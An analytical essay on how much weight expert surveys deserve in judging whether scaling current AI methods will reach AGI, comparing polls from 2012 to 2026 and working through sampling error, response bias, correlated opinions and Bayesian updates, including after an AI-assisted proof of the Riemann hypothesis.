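Experts have said that AI would be unable for decades to do tasks that it then did within a year or two, so such a prediction is a weak argument when the task has a checkable answer. The Riemann hypothesis is an especially good test because people chose it in advance. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, observed that after earlier successes a sceptic could still ask whether AI was just solving the famous problems that happened to suit it.

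It is a much longer step from there to the claim that scaling is enough for AGI. How far a success should move someone depends on how strongly their doubts about scaling had ruled it out. Suppose you gave scaling a 20% chance of being enough. You also thought that AI had a 10% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 if scaling was enough, and 5% if it was not. After the proof, your probability that scaling is enough should be

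(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 33%

If you had instead thought the proof had only a 1% chance in a world where scaling falls short, the answer would be 71%. The proof should therefore greatly weaken the doubts of people who thought scaling would fall short because language models could not do creative mathematics, but it should have much less effect on people who doubted scaling for other reasons.

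Some LEAP members had other reasons. One wrote in 2025 that AI could be expected to reach "superhuman performance in formal closed-system domains" such as mathematics and programming, but that "robust informal reasoning about the messy open world" would probably take new architectural breakthroughs. This member was right about mathematics. Others were most worried about metacognition, which includes a system's ability to detect gaps in its knowledge and direct its own learning. One wrote, "I don't know how to solve this with RL [reinforcement learning]." The median expert forecast that 55% of the panel would consider metacognition a serious weakness at the end of 2030, while 50% would say the same of an inability to generalise and 30% of shallow reasoning.

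METR's results from November 2026 fit that pattern. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These early results cover a few tasks, and the record of past forecasts is a reason not to assume the weakness will last.

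Methods also changed between some of the forecasts and their outcomes. The people who underestimated AI's chances at the Mathematical Olympiad answered in 2022, and the systems that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 were reasoning models. The forecasters may have underestimated scaling, or they may have failed to foresee a new kind of training. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast is better evidence about existing methods because GPT-5.2 beat it within weeks, but it is based on 15 problems.

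It is hard to tell how much was new in the work on the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents ran on a model the company had not released, so outsiders cannot see how much its design differed from 2025 models. Running 10,000 agents at once looks like scaling. But Lean works by explicit logical rules, so a supporter of symbolic AI could say that a neural network proposed the steps and a symbolic program checked them. A supporter of scaling would call Lean a tool, one of the modest additions that scaling supporters have always allowed.

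Forecasting benchmark scores well also does not show whose view of AGI is right. Among the AI Digest participants, whose median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030, those who expected it later forecast the year's results about as well as those who expected it sooner. The AI Futures Project remarked that the participants' accuracy, taken naively, suggests that 2030 is on track. Forecasters with different timelines may be similarly accurate because, as Epoch AI suggests, two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what the scores mean, as Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, do. Lifland takes fast progress on benchmarks as a sign that AGI is fairly near, while Erdil thinks that benchmarks leave out much of what an AI system would need to do people's jobs.

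## How much weight the surveys deserve

Nobody can yet check the opinion that scaling will fall short of AGI, unlike a predicted test score, which forecasters can check within a year or two. For now, the weight that opinion deserves depends on how pollsters ran the surveys and what the respondents are in a position to know.

### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Date | Population | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Definition of AGI | Result |
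|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Two conference groups, a Greek AI society, the most-cited AI authors | 170 | 31% | "By what year would you see" a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of it? | AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 50% by 2040 |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Authors of at least two recent papers on language processing | 327 | About 5% of the population | Will "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" solve "any important real-world problem or application" in the field? | None needed, since the question was about language | 17% agreed |
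| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778, of whom 1,714 answered this question | 15% | When will it be possible, or how likely is it by a given year? | Unaided machines do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 50% by 2047 |
| AAAI | Published March 2025, survey dates not given | The society's community | 475, with no figure for this question | Not published | How likely is "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI? | None given | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
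| LEAP, Wave 8 | April–May 2026 | Computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy specialists | 339 experts over the first three waves | About 7% of listed candidates joined | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that it exists, and if so, when? | Beats a top-tenth professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at up to five times the human cost | 80% by 2100; if so, 50% by 2050 |

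The 83% of language researchers and 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted scaling were answering different questions. Michael and colleagues told the language researchers to assume all the chips and data that this century could supply, but the AAAI didn't ask its respondents to assume this. A researcher who expects electricity to run short in the 2030s could have agreed that scaling would be enough for language and still told the AAAI that AGI was unlikely.

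The dates in the table are also similar, even though they refer to different milestones. Müller and Bostrom asked when AI would match a typical worker in most professions, while LEAP's milestone was performance near the top of every desk job. The surveys were also taken in different years, and the midpoints were about 27, 24 and 24 years after people answered. Müller and Bostrom had warned that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked, which would suggest that people choose a number that feels comfortable without thinking it through.

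Not every poll fits that rule. The midpoint forecast in AI Impacts' surveys was 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, about four-fifths of 123 participants said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never come. Researchers' forecasts do change, although the recent ones are uncomfortably close to what the rule predicts.

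*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on AI Impacts' first survey, provides better evidence of real agreement. It compares the survey's result with a separate poll by Toby Walsh, who asked roboticists and AI experts in general an almost identical question. The three groups' dates for a 50% chance fell within eight years of one another. By contrast, in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asking one population about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years. The forecasts seem to depend more on how respondents understand the question than on which group is asked.

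### Sampling error and larger errors

The margin of error is the easiest of the surveys' problems to calculate, and the least important. If a share p of n randomly chosen people give some answer, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin of error for 76% of 475 people is 3.8 percentage points. If only 55% of them answered the question, as with the AAAI's questions on reasoning, the sample falls to 261 and the margin grows to 5.2 points. If only 31% answered, as with the questions on embodied AI, the margin would be 6.9 points. Even then, the low end of the range would be 69%, so doubters would still be a majority.

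All of these figures assume a random sample, but the AAAI's respondents selected themselves. No formula gives a margin of error for that, but we can calculate how the result would change if doubters were more likely than others to respond. In the survey, 76% of respondents were doubters and 24% were not. If the field were evenly split, doubters would have to have been 3.2 times as likely to respond (76 ÷ 24). If they were twice as likely, the true share of doubters would be 61%, and if they were one and a half times as likely, it would be 68%.

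Response rates do sometimes differ by the smallest of these amounts. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average person they invited. If the response rates of believers and doubters differed by a similar amount, the AAAI's result would shift by eight points, which is more than any of the sampling margins but not enough to remove the majority.

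The gap could be bigger, though, because AI Impacts kept its invitation vague, while the AAAI's respondents could see that they were choosing questions about AGI. Strong feelings about a topic may well affect who responds more than seniority does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts with an estimated response rate of 10%, notes that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

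AI Impacts checked whether interest in the subject had skewed its survey by looking separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have joined because of the subject, and their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, the same as everyone else's. The AAAI could run a similar check by comparing people who work on AGI with people who don't.

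Published response rates need careful reading because they depend on who is counted. The University College London team reported 7.6% for its 2024 survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey, which is about the share left after removing the unfinished questionnaires and the fifth of the completed ones that the London team apparently excluded.

Question wording can distort the results more than any of this. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group gave probabilities of human extinction nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers as "1 in X". AI Impacts knows of no other case of so large an effect. A bigger sample would have given a more precise average of the answers to whichever version the pollster used, without revealing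 the problem.

### The argument from expert opinion

So far the issue has been whether 76% is a fair estimate of what researchers think. Someone who cites it as evidence about AI itself needs a further argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. The respondents have knowledge that bears on whether scaling is enough.
2. They understood the question in the same way.
3. They reached their judgments independently.
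4. Judgments of this kind, by people like them, tend to be right.
5. So what most of them believe is probably true.

Any of the first four could be false even if every AI researcher in the world had answered.

The respondents know a lot about AI, but some know more about building it than about where it is going. On a scale from 0 to 9, Müller and Bostrom's respondents rated their expertise at an average of 6.26 in technical AI work and 5.85 on the survey's questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to AI Impacts' 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract more junior people because they have less email to answer.

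Senior researchers seem less likely to answer these surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a 2019 survey of researchers who published at two leading conferences, respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often that work is cited) than non-respondents. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, citations had no significant effect on when respondents expected human-level AI, so a shortage of senior researchers may not distort the results much.

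More seriously, nobody knows what general intelligence requires. To judge whether current methods are enough, a person has to compare what they can do with what AGI needs, and expertise in AI helps mainly with knowing what the methods can do.

Readers can't assume that everyone who took the AAAI survey was answering the same question, because it defined neither AGI nor "current AI approaches". AI Impacts did give a definition, and it tested how people understood its questions by having them talk aloud while they tried them out.

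The AAAI's failure to set a definition of AGI does less harm than it might seem to. Anyone who thinks scaling is unlikely to reach a low bar must also think it unlikely to reach a higher one. Under the strictest definition that any respondent had in mind, all the doubters would still have doubted, and some of the others might have joined them. So 76% is probably too low a figure for the respondents' doubts about a very demanding kind of AGI, and too high for an easy kind.

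A thousand people who all copied one person's opinion provide no more evidence than that person did. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, raises this worry about believers in near-term AGI, recalling a description of people sitting in a circle and telling one another earlier and earlier dates. Sceptics in the same department could likewise push one another toward later dates.

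People can also share a mistake without ever talking, because they read the same papers. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, the average of n opinions is worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 475 people and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 10. With 0.01 it is about 83. Nobody has measured r for opinions about scaling, but it doesn't take much shared error to turn a large crowd into a small one.

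There is some evidence that researchers weren't simply copying their colleagues' views, at least in 2022. The language researchers thought that 47% of their colleagues believed in scaling, but only 17% believed in it themselves. If they had been copying the views they thought their colleagues held, they would have split nearly evenly. Sarma and colleagues also note that people who work together and look at the same data often disagree about AGI, which suggests that shared evidence doesn't lead everyone to the same answer.

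When experts have misjudged AI's abilities, they have usually underestimated them. They have no track record on whether a whole approach will lead to AGI, because no such question has been settled. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception", and they did not claim to offer well-founded predictions.

Building AI is also a different skill from forecasting it. Researchers can find out within days whether a change to how a model learns helped, but nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting what a field will achieve in 20 years. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later served on its 2025 panel, declined to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". His complaint was about questions on the dangers of AI, but it applies equally well to answers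 that scaling is "unlikely" to produce general AI.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, accepts that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and probably not very reliable. But she argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that no one can avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. She argues that rough guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than "the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is called upon" to decide.

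That is a good answer to anyone who would ignore researchers altogether, but it sets a low standard. Dietterich wanted money for research that assesses each risk properly, which would be better than either kind of guess. Grace would probably not object, since she says the surveys' hazy results often need more dedicated analysis.

Her reply is stronger for the question about scaling than for the questions about dates, because whether a method has a built-in limit is partly an engineering question, and engineers get practice at answering those. But some of the LEAP experts who thought language models were the wrong kind of system for creative mathematics were also making an engineering judgment, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was evidence against that judgment.

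### How far to change your mind

Partly true premises still leave some evidence. To see how much, suppose you start out 50% confident that current methods are enough for AGI, and then learn that most researchers doubt it. You think such a majority was 90% likely if the methods are not enough, and 60% likely if they are. Your confidence should fall to

(0.50 × 0.60) ÷ (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.90) = 40%

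If you put the second figure at 30% instead, your confidence should fall to 25%. People who disagree about how seriously to take the survey are disagreeing about how often researchers would doubt a method that was going to work.

The 90% figure is fairly easy to defend. If current methods lack something essential, most of the people who use them every day would probably notice. The figure is below 100% because excitement or money could keep them from seeing the problem.

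For the second figure, 60% is reasonable if you think researchers tend to doubt scaling whether or not it would work. Their field has a history of broken promises, which makes caution respectable. About 60% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did not select neural networks, just as those networks were starting to succeed. The AAAI's sample was self-selected and mostly academic. To justify 30%, you would want a survey with a clear definition and a high response rate, from people who had been good at recognising which methods would succeed. No survey so far meets all of these conditions, so 60% seems closer to the right figure.

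Repeating the calculation with the language researchers' 83% and the same figures would lower your estimate from 40% to 31%. This would treat the two surveys as separate pieces of evidence about one question, even though the questions differed and many of the respondents had presumably learned from the same successes and failures.

The AAAI survey's respondents were judging the methods of early 2025 or before. Their doubts are weaker evidence about the methods of late 2026, because they might have doubted the older methods even if the newer ones are enough. If you raise the second figure from 60% to 80% to allow for this, you end up at 47%, hardly below where you started.

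### Citing the surveys against near-term AGI

People who use the surveys to argue that AGI is not close have more than an appeal to authority. The claim that scaling will produce AGI within a few years is about particular methods, and most researchers who answered the AAAI and language surveys doubted claims of roughly that kind. The AAAI majority is large enough that it would reflect a minority view only if doubters were much more likely to respond. The surveys about dates, which allowed for new methods too, still put the midpoint in the 2040s or later. Those who expect scaling to produce AGI soon may be right, but they should explain what so many of their colleagues have missed.

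The case is stronger when it comes with a reason. Bouchard points to AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself. Even on implausibly generous assumptions about how much they play, professionals need about 23 years, so people learned the game more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard argues that no amount of scaling makes up for such slow learning, because real jobs keep changing and there will never be enough data for each change.

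But the surveys also count against extreme confidence that AGI is far away. Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, whereas AI Impacts' respondents gave a more demanding milestone a 10% chance by 2027. Bouchard doesn't claim to follow the experts, and calls herding toward their forecasts bad practice. But someone who cites the experts to rebut believers in scaling has to take these forecasts into account too.

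In the comments on Bouchard's essay, David Mathers of the Forecasting Research Institute argued that hearing about LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress should have shifted Bouchard's extreme view at least slightly, even before he read the survey. Bouchard refused to change his view on that basis, then read the survey and found that the institute had asked members to predict one another's votes. Mathers was right that a large gap between your view and the experts' is itself evidence, but it was reasonable for Bouchard to check the survey question first.

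### Discounting the surveys

One argument for setting the surveys aside is their age. The most recent answers on whether scaling is enough date from early 2025 at the latest, and possibly from before the first reasoning models. Since then, AI has done some of the things that doubters said it couldn't. In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. A year later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. The proof doesn't refute Bouchard's argument about slow learning, but a respondent who doubted scaling mainly because models seemed unable to discover anything might well answer differently today.

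They can add that few of the respondents are likely to have trained one of the largest models, and that most of the frontier company staff whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research. Experts have also usually underestimated AI progress, so it makes sense to adjust their forecasts toward faster progress.

Discounting a survey only removes evidence, however. The person in the example who throws out the AAAI's result goes back from 40% to 50%, and needs another reason to go higher, such as the recent proofs. Ignorance also can't explain all of the doubt, since Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, still had doubts about scaling in late 2025.
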